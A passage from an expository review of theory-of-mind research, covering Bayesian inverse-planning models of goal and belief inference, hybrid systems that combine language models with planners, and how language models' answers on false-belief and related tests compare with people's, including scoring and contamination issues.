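Baker and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 with short animations of a dot, described to participants as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. In some mazes a wall blocked the direct route, and in others the wall had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and 16 participants rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 animations, the researchers compared the average ratings with several models' predictions. Three models were inverse planners. One assumed that an agent has a single fixed goal, another that its goal can change on the way, and the third that it may have a subgoal to visit first. The alternative to inverse planning was a simple motion-cue model, which took the goal to be whatever the agent had just moved towards.

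A second group of 16 saw the path first, then rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third experiment, 23 participants watched an alien reach its goal from one or more starting places and predicted its route from a new one. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average answers, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relation.

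| | Goal so far | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planner, fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Inverse planner, goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Inverse planner, possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best planner in the first two experiments, because an agent that heads straight for something usually wants it. The two gave different predictions when the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it. The alien's latest step might then point equally towards goals A and B, so the rule gave them about equal ratings. People rated A nearly twice as likely, apparently because an alien bound for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning predicts this judgment because it takes into account the route not taken as well as the last movement.

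The results also show that the framework leaves modelers a lot of freedom. No single inverse planner fit best in all three experiments, and the best-fitting β ranged from 0.5 for the hindsight task to 5 for the route task. Cross-validation, which fits a model on some scenarios and scores it on others, guards against overfitting within an experiment, but it doesn't stop modelers from choosing new assumptions for each experiment. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) is stricter, fixing β and all other parameters in advance and using the same values across its four experiments.

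The aliens could see the whole maze, so the 2009 models did not need to represent false beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added them. In its scenario, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks serve the campus, but there are only two parking spots, one of them hidden behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People judge that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck might be around the corner, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

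To reproduce this, the model adds two steps before the choice of action. It computes what the student can see from where he stands, and then how that changes his beliefs. Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first expected to find in the hidden spot. Another 176 people did a harder task with three food carts. They knew the customer's order of preference and had to infer from his movements which cart stood where. If he looks at the north cart, checks the west one and returns to the north, people conclude that his favourite is in the west but closed, and his second choice is in the north.

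The researchers compared the full model with two versions that each lacked a part, and with a formula that predicted ratings directly from features of the movement.

| | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

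When the model ignored the effort of walking, its predictions about desires got worse and its predictions about beliefs failed, as we would expect if people infer the two together. The motion-cue model matched the full model on beliefs, but its predictions fell into two clusters while people's ratings were spread out. It also needed ten fitted weights for the truck task and another 48 for the cart task. The full model worked on both tasks with the same principles, which is better evidence for it than any single high correlation.

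The correlation of 0.91 for desires is less impressive than it looks. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the hidden spot and coming back, and people's ratings of desire hardly varied within a type. When Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no detectable relation to people's desire ratings and only a modest relation to their belief ratings.

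### Can a mind do this, and are people rational?

The most common objection is that inverse planning requires too much computation. For the food carts, the model computed a plan for every combination of 24 possible worlds and the beliefs the customer might have started with. Exact planning under uncertainty quickly becomes impractical as situations grow, and real situations are far more complex than a choice among three carts.

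Baker and colleagues reply that their theory is at Marr's computational level, so it makes no claim about the steps people take. People need not consider every combination of belief and desire at once. They might guess at the student's beliefs, infer his desires from his path, and then use those desires to revise the guess. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) offers another reply. It proposes that people compare an action with only the few alternatives that the context brings to mind. For example, someone watching the character with the fruit does not ask why she didn't climb out of the window. The paper uses language models to generate these alternatives, whereas earlier tests gave the inverse planning model its options.

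These replies make inverse planning more plausible as a theory of people but less useful as a standard for machines. Matching a process usually means matching its steps, which a computational-level theory does not specify. A computer that works through every combination could match people's ratings while using a different process.

Inverse planning also leaves open whether people infer mental states with a theory or by simulation. The forward model could be a set of tacit principles about what people do. It could also be the observer's own ability to plan, applied to another person's beliefs and desires, and Baker and colleagues suggested in 2009 that people could run their own planning process in reverse. Both versions would produce the same predictions. The experiments are evidence against simple cue-reading, at least when the people being observed are walking around buildings, but they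 are not evidence for or against simulation.

Another difficulty is that the models were fitted to average ratings. Suppose that 100 people see the character take the box, and 78 are certain that she prefers oranges while the other 22 are certain that she prefers apples. Their average is 0.78, exactly the model's answer, although none of them holds a graded probability. A crowd of such people would be unlikely to match the model across dozens of different scenarios, but average ratings cannot rule this out, so the claim that each person holds graded probabilities needs evidence from individuals.

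Psychologists have also collected many examples of people failing to maximise expected utility, which seems to undermine a theory built on rational agents. Baker and colleagues answer that the theory describes what observers assume about others, and that observers may well overestimate how rational people are. They count people's surprise at such examples as evidence for their view, since people who expected each other to be irrational would not be surprised. People may also be good at planning a walk to get food. Their answer is good, but the experiment did not test it hard. The researchers left out five of the 78 original truck scenarios because they did not fit any rational interpretation. A theory of this kind could most easily fail in such cases, where people have to make sense of behaviour that looks senseless.

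### Tests built on the theory

Inverse planning has also given researchers ideas for testing machines. AGENT, which Tianmin Shu and colleagues published in 2021, borrows its method from experiments with infants. A machine is shown animations of figures pursuing goals. In one example, a figure jumps over a wall to reach an object. The wall then disappears, and the figure either goes straight to the object or jumps anyway. A machine that expects agents to avoid needless effort should rate the jump as more surprising. Other animations test whether the machine expects a figure's preferences to stay the same, and whether it can infer how much a figure wants something from the obstacles the figure is willing to overcome.

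BigToM, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the idea to text, using generated stories that follow the causal chain from what a character perceives to what she believes and does. Because the stories share this structure, a researcher can ask about any link in the chain. In the Sally-Anne story, the researcher could describe what Sally saw and ask where she will look (a forward question), or say that she went straight to the box and ask whether she knew about the move (a backward question). According to Hu and colleagues, Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4's pattern of answers resembled people's.

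The answer to a backward question is the result of an inversion, but a model can reach it without inverting anything. It may have learned from stories that people who go straight to a new hiding place have usually been told about it. Muchovej and colleagues' consistency test, on which GPT-4o fell short, addresses this problem.

### Building the process in

Engineers can avoid this uncertainty by building the inversion explicitly into the system. Baker and colleagues wrote their forward models by hand, which works for a maze but not for a kitchen full of cupboards. Most newer systems use a language model for some of the steps, and they differ in which steps.

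In one design, the language model supplies the probabilities of actions. BIP-ALM (Jin and colleagues, 2024) does this for videos and descriptions of people at home, as *Who Knows What* (2026) explains. For example, if the hypothesis is that a woman wants a glass and thinks there is one in the cupboard, the language model estimates how likely she would be to walk to the fridge. The system then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. LIMP (Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for interactions between people, and *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one for longer sequences of actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the approach to a robot that builds something with a human partner but cannot see the partner's target. The language model lists plausible next moves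 for each possible target, and the system compares them with what the partner did.

*AutoToM* (2025) also automates the choice of which mental states to consider. It proposes a set of variables, makes an inference, and revises the set if the inference is too uncertain. Thought-tracing (Hyunwoo Kim et al., 2025) likewise calls a language model within a structured procedure for weighing hypotheses.

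All of these systems weigh hypotheses explicitly, but when a language model supplies the probabilities, the forward model inside it can't be inspected directly. The language model may assign the woman's trip to the fridge a low probability through planning, because the trip would be a wasteful way to look for a glass, or without planning, because the words "glass" and "fridge" seldom occur together.

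A different design uses the language model only for translation. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, present LaBToM, which judges sentences about a player searching a maze for keys hidden in boxes, such as "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key". A language model turns the sentence into a formula about probabilities, in which "believes" requires the player to be at least 75% confident and "might" requires at least 20%. A hand-built inverse planner infers from the player's movements what she probably believes, and the system checks the formula against those inferred beliefs.

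About 200 people rated such sentences on a seven-point scale, and LaBToM's scores correlated with their average ratings at 0.76. GPT-4o's best correlation was 0.52, even with a full description of the scene and examples of human ratings, and it gave high scores to many statements that people thought unlikely. The comparison somewhat favours LaBToM, because Ying and colleagues chose the thresholds for words like "might" to maximise this correlation. But the choice of thresholds can't explain why the correlation fell to 0.10 when they made the planner assume that the player already knew where the keys were.

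LIRAS goes further, and has a language model write the forward model itself. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, tested it on the original food-truck animations, among others. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the instructions given to human participants and writes a small program describing the environment: the trucks, the walls, the parking spots and the moves a student can make. If the program is invalid, the system tries again.
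2. The language model writes a description of the agent. It lists what the student might believe about the hidden spot and how much he might like each truck, and specifies what he can see. Every possibility starts with the same probability.
3. The model, which can also process images, goes through each frame of the animation square by square and records what is there. The system works out the student's moves from the changes between frames.
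4. An inverse planner calculates how good each move would be for a student with each combination of beliefs and desires, converts these values to probabilities with softmax, and applies Bayes' rule. It returns graded ratings, such as how much the student probably likes Mexican food.

The researchers compared these graded ratings with people's. On the food trucks, the correlation was 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. The hand-built model of 2017 had reached 0.78 and 0.91 on nearly the same scenarios, so LIRAS did about as well on beliefs and worse on desires, though nobody had written a food-truck model for it. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 0.52 and 0.45. To test the planner's contribution, Ying and colleagues kept the programs from the first three steps but had Gemini make the final judgement instead. The correlations fell to 0.03 for beliefs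 and 0.19 for desires, so Gemini could describe the situation well enough for a planner to solve it but could not draw the inference itself.

They also ran five versions of a game in which a player collects keys to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. In one animation, the player heads for a distant key. If each key opens only one door, people think she wants gem B, since she would have picked up nearer keys for the others. If keys are reusable, the distant key also opens the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's ratings changed in the same way, but o3's did not. Across the five versions, LIRAS's correlations with people were 0.74 to 0.79. The correlations between two random halves of the human participants were similar, at 0.73 to 0.80, so there was little room to do better. However, o3 did equally well on four versions and fell behind only when keys were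 reusable. Because o3 dates from early 2025, its scores are weak evidence of what current language models can do without a planner.

Such comparisons are rare. Ying and colleagues note that most earlier work of this kind with video, including BIP-ALM and LIMP, tested whether a system chose the right answer to a question. A system can choose "apple-lover" every time and still be 99% sure where people are 60% sure. LIRAS has so far worked only in grid worlds, with a list of possible actions supplied in advance, whereas people often work out for themselves what somebody could have done.

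The other obstacle is speed, since a planner has to solve a new planning problem for each hypothesis. *MindZero* (2026) therefore drops the explicit calculation and trains a language model to produce hypotheses and their probabilities directly. Baker and colleagues made a similar suggestion about people in 2017, that a network might learn to approximate the results of inverse planning in a single quick pass. The output of such a network looks like a posterior, but we can't tell from its form whether the network still compares what each belief and desire would have led the person to do.

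## Comparing a model's answers with people's answers

Researchers can measure answer match without knowing how a person or a model reached an answer, by giving both the same stories and checking whether their answers agree. Most studies instead compare the share of questions a model got right with the share people got right. But a model and people can have the same score and still disagree on many of the questions, and either may get a question wrong for reasons unrelated to understanding minds.

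### The first scores

Kosinski's 2024 study tested models on forty false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75% of them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, a research assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis wrote all forty by hand, to prevent models from relying on memorised items. Hu and colleagues note that Kosinski compared the models with children's scores from earlier studies. A stricter comparison needs a human baseline, meaning people's measured answers to the same items that the model receives.

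Strachan and colleagues gave each of five tests to about 50 people, and to each model in 15 separate chats. The tests covered false beliefs, faux pas, irony, hints (such as remarking on the heat to get someone to open a window) and "strange stories" about lies, bluffs and misunderstandings. The table shows how the models scored relative to people.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
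| False belief | Same | Same | Same |
| Irony | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Hints | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Strange stories | Higher | No clear difference | Lower |
| Faux pas | Lower | Lower | Higher |

People and models were nearly perfect on the false-belief stories, so that test could not distinguish the models from people or from one another. GPT-4 scored low on the faux pas test because it usually declined to say what the speaker knew. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, people say no, but GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. It had apparently made the same inference as people but would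 not commit to it. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop the model from making unsupported claims may have caused this caution.

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people on reasoning about mental states, such as beliefs about beliefs. A statement's order is the number of mental states in it, so "I think you believe" is second-order. The test has seven stories of about 200 words. Each comes with ten true-or-false statements about mental states, from second to sixth order, and ten of similar length about plain facts. More than 29,000 people in the UK judged one statement each. GPT-4's overall score on the mental-state statements did not differ significantly from people's, though it scored higher than they did at the sixth order. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, scored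 slightly below people. The study appeared in 2026, but the researchers tested the models in 2023 and January 2024.

Another Google model, LaMDA, answered "true" to every statement. Half the statements were true, so it scored 50%. A model that guessed at random would score about the same, as would one that understood some statements and was misled by others.

### Altered stories and newer models

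Ullman also misled GPT-3.5 with changes other than making the popcorn bag transparent. When the story said that Sam, who finds the bag labelled "chocolate", cannot read, GPT-3.5 still gave a 98% probability that she believed it held chocolate. The probability was 97% when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. Natalie Shapira and colleagues later tested the transparent version more systematically, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time.

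Melanie Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM, a program that automatically generates stories designed to make models fail. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) reports that accuracy on these stories fell as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. These results show that the models had serious weaknesses, but they do not estimate how often the models misjudge beliefs in ordinary stories, because the test stories were designed to be difficult.

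Newer models handle most of Ullman's alterations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer: GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. Ullman's stories had been public since 2023, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. Claude got full marks on every misleading-label story, including the one with a transparent container, when its reasoning was switched on, but did worse when it was switched off. In that mode, it once answered that a man who had just put toys into a shoe box would believe his own "nike shoes" label, then corrected itself when asked why.

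The models still did poorly on two altered stories. In the first, somebody moves an object between see-through containers while its owner is out, so the owner should see where it is when they return. GPT-5 got half marks, and the other models got none. In the second, the object sits on top of the containers instead of inside them, and no model got any marks. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are harder than they look because the reader has to picture the room.

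The stories may also be ambiguous. In Ullman's original, John comes back to a room where his cat is now in a clear plastic box, and the text adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could take this to mean that he hasn't noticed the cat. The transparent-bag story doesn't have this problem, because Sam reads the label and so must be looking at the bag. Ambiguity cannot explain all the errors, because GPT-3.5 still failed when Ullman added that John looked carefully around the room. People's answers to the same stories would help show whether it explains the newer models' errors, but de Haan and colleagues scored the models against the intended answers.

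Models also do worse on unfamiliar plots. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) used a program to generate stories in which characters move between rooms. GPT-4 scored 100% on a five-event Sally-Anne story but 75% on random stories of the same length, and R1 fell from 100% to 87%. Twelve students who each answered questions about 50 generated stories averaged 96%. On stories of 100 events, with questions such as "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?", GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 scored only nine points apart, although OpenAI had released them years apart.

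*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the story with a game in which a model must act on what it infers. Two copies of the model each play a person with a given profession. Both see the same four words and must pick the same one without communicating. A choice that players naturally converge on in this way is called a Schelling point. Both players' prompts state exactly who knows whose profession. Suppose the players are a chef and a gardener and the words are "oven", "spade", "basil" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "basil", which suits both. If only the gardener knows the other's profession, they should choose "oven", because the chef has no reason to think of gardening. If neither knows, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either profession.

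Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all games of the first two kinds. It did poorly when neither player knew the other's profession, unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models made the expected choice in only 20 to 30% of the games where one player was better informed. They often behaved as if the other player had the same information as they did, an error similar to the human curse of knowledge.

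Rocca and colleagues worked out the expected words by reasoning about the game. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers match a theory of how rational players should choose, but people might choose differently. For example, a chef who knows nothing about the other player might well pick the first word on the list.

### Equal scores, different answers

A model with a perfect score may not match people's answers, because people make mistakes. Zhuang Chen and colleagues gave people the tasks in *ToMBench* (2024), which covers many kinds of theory-of-mind test. People's average scores ranged from 70% on one kind of task to 97% on another. A model that answered every question correctly in the hardest category would disagree with 30% of people's answers. GPT-4 scored lower than people overall (75% compared with 86%) but higher on the false-belief tasks, where its advantage made it more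 accurate than people without making it more like them.

Even equal scores can conceal disagreement. Suppose that a person and a model each answer 100 two-choice questions and each get 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, we should expect both to be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both to be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would therefore agree on 68% by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds this level:

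κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 68% of the questions, κ is 0. If they agree on 92%, κ is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. The difference depends only on how many of their 20 errors they share.

| Questions both get wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 16 | 92% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

The person and the model both score 80% in all four rows. Researchers call this use of kappa a measure of error consistency. Calculating it requires the person's and the model's answers to every question, so published totals are not enough. When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers should also check whether the person and the model give the same wrong answer. For example, one might wrongly say that Sally will look in the box, and the other that she will ask Anne.

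Two systems can have a high κ without thinking alike, because some questions are so long or badly worded that almost anyone will get them wrong. Researchers can allow for this by also calculating κ between pairs of people. If two people typically reach 0.4, a model that reaches 0.4 with each of them errs as they do, while a model that reaches only 0.1 does not, however accurate it is.

*Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (Attanasio, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of similar totals with different errors. The researchers gave ChatGPT 58 short stories in Italian and asked what emotion the main character would feel. GPT-4 named the right emotion in 38, and a group of 54 typical adults averaged 40, a difference that was not significant. But GPT-4 got all three envy stories right, while the adults averaged 1.8, and it did poorly on anger. The envy contrast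 could be luck, since there were only three such stories, but comparing only totals would miss differences of this kind.

The study also shows that a finding of "no significant difference" can be weak evidence of similarity. Autistic adults averaged 35 out of 58, significantly fewer than typical adults, and GPT-4's score of 38 did not differ significantly from either group's average. GPT-4 cannot closely resemble both groups, because they differed from each other, but one run through 58 stories was too little data to tell which group it was closer to.

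### When people disagree

Nearly everyone gives the same answer to most false-belief stories, but everyday situations are less clear. Sensible people will disagree about whether a friend who hasn't replied to a message is angry or busy. If 70% say "angry" and 30% say "busy", there may be no correct answer to score a model against. A common solution is to count the majority answer as correct.

Scoring a model against the majority answer rewards the wrong behaviour if the aim is to match people. Suppose 70% of people answer "angry" and 30% answer "busy". A model that always says "angry" scores 100%, while a model that gives the two answers in the same proportions as people scores only 70%. An alternative is to measure the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the human split. This gap is 0.3 for the first model, because three in ten of its answers would have to change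 from "angry" to "busy", and 0 for the second.

| | Agrees with the majority | Agrees with a randomly chosen person | Distance from people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "angry" | 100% | 70% | 0.3 |
| Says "angry" 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 0 |

The middle column shows that comparing the model with individuals instead of the majority does not solve the problem. The second model agrees with a randomly chosen person 58% of the time, because both say "angry" in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "busy" in 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The model that ignores the minority still does better. The second model, which answers as people do, scores higher only when its distribution of answers is compared with theirs.

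Street and colleagues had the data for such a comparison. On average, about 200 people judged each statement, and the researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to "true" and to "false". But they reduced both to a single answer by counting anything above 50% as "true", so a statement that 51% of people accepted counted the same as one that 99% accepted. This let them compare scores, which was the purpose of the study, but it discarded information about which statements divided people and whether the models were uncertain about the same ones.

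Strachan and colleagues came closer to comparing distributions. They wrote three versions of each of six stories, one suggesting that the speaker knew something, one suggesting that she did not, and one suggesting neither. They then asked people and models whether it was more likely that she knew or did not know. The table shows how often the reply was "unsure" or "impossible to tell".

| Version | People | GPT-4 |
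|---|---|---|
| Suggests she didn't know | 4% | 7% |
| Neutral | 9% | 47% |
| Suggests she knew | 0% | 19% |

GPT-4's answers shifted in the same direction as people's when the story changed, so it would pass a test that checks only the direction of the shift. But in the neutral version, GPT-4 answered "unsure" 37 percentage points more often than people did, so at least 37% of its answers would have to change to match theirs. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 never said they were unsure, which was closer to what people did. GPT-4's answer is arguably better, since the neutral stories give no reason to prefer either explanation. People chose one anyway, and a model trained to imitate them would have to do the same.

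People also disagreed about whether somebody had said something they shouldn't have, which the test treats as obvious. When a story contained a faux pas, only 84% of people reported such a remark, whereas all the models always did. In the other two versions, GPT-4 reported an offensive remark about as often as people did (15% against 19% for the neutral stories, and 28% against 30% when the speaker seemed to know), while LLaMA2 reported one every time.

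Other studies, such as Ying and colleagues' test of sentences about a player searching for keys, ask for graded ratings and report how closely a model's ratings correlate with people's. Correlation is also an incomplete measure. If people rate three statements at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a model rates them at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the correlation is 1 because the model's ratings rise in a straight line with people's. Yet the model is almost certain of the first statement, which people think unlikely. Researchers should therefore also report the average difference between the ratings, which here is 0.45.

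Both people's answers and a model's answers can give a misleading distribution. Some of the 30% who say "busy" may have misread the story. Street and colleagues asked people to explain their answers and removed nonsensical replies, which helps. A model's answers vary from run to run partly because of temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. At a temperature of 0, a model picks its most probable answer almost every time, so a 70/30 split in its probabilities would look like certainty. Researchers can avoid this by reading the probabilities directly, if the developer makes them available. Even then, a 70% probability from one model is different from 70 out of 100 people each being sure of their answer.

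### Passing without understanding minds

A score can exaggerate a model's ability if the test items contain a shortcut. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen, but only because forks are usually kept there. If the story is reversed, so that Anne leaves the fork in the bedroom and Sally moves it to the kitchen, a model that relies on where forks are usually kept will still answer "kitchen" and be wrong. Kosinski's reversed stories guard against this shortcut.

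A different problem is contamination, which means that the model's training text included the test items or something very similar. GPT-4 scored 100% on Sally-Anne but 75% on random stories of the same length. We would expect this drop if its training text included the famous story, though the random stories may also be harder. Getachew and Saparov found that no five consecutive words from their stories appeared in C4, a large collection of web text often used in training. Models are therefore unlikely to have memorised these stories, but they may have been trained on others with the same general plot.

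Recognising a familiar kind of story does not always help a model answer correctly. De Haan and colleagues gave Claude a story in which Adu puts a flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning, Claude correctly recognised a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. It did not allow for the flower being in plain view, which made the suitcase the intended answer.

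"Training away" failed items makes contamination harder to control, because papers that report a failure usually print the item in full. If a newer model passes Ullman's story about Mark and the cat, it may be better at tracking beliefs, or its developer may have trained it on that story. Hu and colleagues add that writing new items is not enough, because a company that offers its model only through an online service could train on the questions researchers send. Post-training on such material can also teach the model new shortcuts. De Haan and colleagues' new stories rule out simple memorisation of Ullman's text, but not training on many similar stories.

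### Failing for other reasons

Scores can also underestimate what a model can do. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) investigated why models fail when the container is transparent. In one of its 14 stories, Anna finds a see-through container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Pi and colleagues added one piece of information at a time and gave the model each version 20 times. The later tests in the table left out GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn that version.

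| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

GPT-4 scored 20%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because it followed the label. Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference, so the word "transparent" was probably not the problem. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that Anna recognised the contents. The last two rows show that neither a longer story nor the mention of a mental state accounts for most of the improvement.

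Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was missing a common-sense inference, that people who look at a transparent container recognise what is in it. Whether the failure was due to auxiliary demands depends on what theory of mind includes. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) uses a classification that psychologists drew up from studies of young children, which includes understanding how seeing something leads to knowing about it. By that standard, GPT-4 lacked a part of theory of mind, and the sentence that raised its score to 90% supplied the inference it should have made. GPT-4 could still use Anna's knowledge to work out what she liked, so the failure was in inferring that knowledge from what she saw.

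Altered stories are hard for people too. Strachan and colleagues gave versions of Ullman's alterations to 757 people, who failed on half of them. The models did significantly worse, according to Hu and colleagues, but the gap is smaller than it appears when researchers assume that people would get everything right.

Story length is another auxiliary demand. To isolate its effect, Getachew and Saparov asked two questions about the same 100-event stories. The first asked where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. The second left out beliefs and asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Both questions have the same answer, but every model did better on the second. Getachew and Saparov take the gap as evidence that reasoning about minds is harder for models than following events. However, the second question also identifies the event to look for, which models must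 work out for themselves in the first, and this may explain some of the gap.

Wording can mislead a model even when the facts are clear. Hu and colleagues discuss an item from Shapira and colleagues' test in which a hard drive contains audio files but is, "confusingly", labelled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, and she then reads it. The intended answer is that she believes the boss. But a reader who assumes that writers choose their words for a reason may take "confusingly" as a hint that the engineer will be fooled. Hu and colleagues think that people may be better than models at disregarding such a hint, particularly if the people know they are taking a test.

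Even a meaningless change to a prompt can change a model's answer. GPT-3.5 got Sam's belief about the transparent bag wrong, and Ullman first reported that it also favoured chocolate when the prompt said she was delighted to find the bag and asked what she loved eating. That prompt contained an accidental double space. Without the extra space, the model favoured popcorn, at 58% to 36%. A double space has no bearing on what Sam wants, so a single answer to a single prompt is weak evidence of either success or failure.

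### Making the comparison fair

People and models should get the same items under conditions as similar as possible. Street and colleagues showed each person only one statement, because the models received each statement separately and could not learn from earlier ones. They also let some people keep the story on the screen while answering, since a model always has the text available. Attanasio and colleagues' comparison was less even. ChatGPT's first answers about emotions were too vague, so after each story they asked it to be as precise as possible and scored its second answer.

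Researchers also have to decide which people to compare a model with. Street and colleagues recruited UK residents aged 18 to 65 whose first language was English, Attanasio and colleagues' typical adults were Italians with an average age of about 21, and Getachew and Saparov's baseline came from 12 university students. A model could match one of these groups and not another, as the gap between typical and autistic adults suggests, so a claim of "human-level" performance needs to specify the group.

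Some answers are marked wrong even though they don't misjudge anyone's mental state. On the generated stories, GPT-4's most common error was to say that it lacked enough information, and R1's was to run out of space while retelling the story in its reasoning. Both counted as failures, but neither model had said anything false about what Bob believed. Such replies should form separate categories. People's answers should be separated in the same way. One of Strachan and colleagues' participants lost a mark for answering that a character would "look in the room", which was true but did not name a location.

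Hu and colleagues recommend that test-writers list a task's auxiliary demands and include a control question for each. For the transparent bag, one could ask what Sam can see before asking what she believes. Their advice to test open models limits what researchers can study, because many of the most capable models are available only through their developers' services. With those models, researchers can at best keep the items private until the test, record the model's version and the date, and treat the items as used afterwards.

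The purpose of a test determines how far it should reduce auxiliary demands. A scientist who wants to know whether a model can attribute false beliefs should use short, plain stories, so that failures are not due to length or odd wording. A company that plans to offer a chatbot to distressed people should test it on long, confusing conversations. If the chatbot misjudges what a user believes because it has lost track of an earlier message, the user may be harmed just as much as if the chatbot had no concept of belief.

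## Inferring the process from patterns of answers and choices

A single correct answer can be reached in many ways, but several related answers can rule some of them out. Someone who says that Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket, and then predicts that she will go straight to the box, probably did not use that belief to make the prediction. Researchers can look for such mismatches by asking several questions about the same situation. They can also record a long series of choices and find which procedure best predicts them. Neither method requires access to a system's internals, so both work with people and with models available only as an online service.

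### One set of principles or several

Muchovej and colleagues reasoned that a system with a theory of mind should use the same principles throughout. Their three studies of GPT-4o examined coherence, abstractness and consistency in turn.

To test coherence, they used a setting they call ContainerWorld, the room with a closed box beside the character and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, so there are nine possible contents for the pair. The character cannot see inside, and has one of nine possible beliefs about the contents. He likes both fruits, only apples or only oranges. This gives 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 combinations. The researchers wrote a prompt for each, asked GPT-4o which container the character would open, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

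They compared these probabilities with the predictions of several sets of rules. The full set, which represents human theory of mind, includes what the character believes, what he likes and how far he has to walk. The others leave out one or more of these. GPT-4o matched the full set most closely.

This result is weaker than the number of prompts suggests. The true contents make no difference to a character who cannot see them, so the prompts cover only 27 different combinations of belief and desire. Under the full rules, he goes to the basket in only four of these, when he thinks the box holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some he likes. In the other 23, or 85%, he takes the box. A system that always answered "box" would therefore look quite human. GPT-4o did better, sometimes correctly sending the character across the room, but the evidence that it took beliefs into account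 comes from a small part of the test.

The second study tested abstractness by moving the same problem to a foreign film festival, which Muchovej and colleagues call MovieWorld. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so the character can see only one. The films are action, romance or a mixture, and he has beliefs about which is which but doesn't know the language well enough to ask. Every combination in ContainerWorld has a counterpart here, with the early film replacing the box and the wait replacing the walk. If GPT-4o relied on one general theory, its answers in one world should predict its answers in the other.

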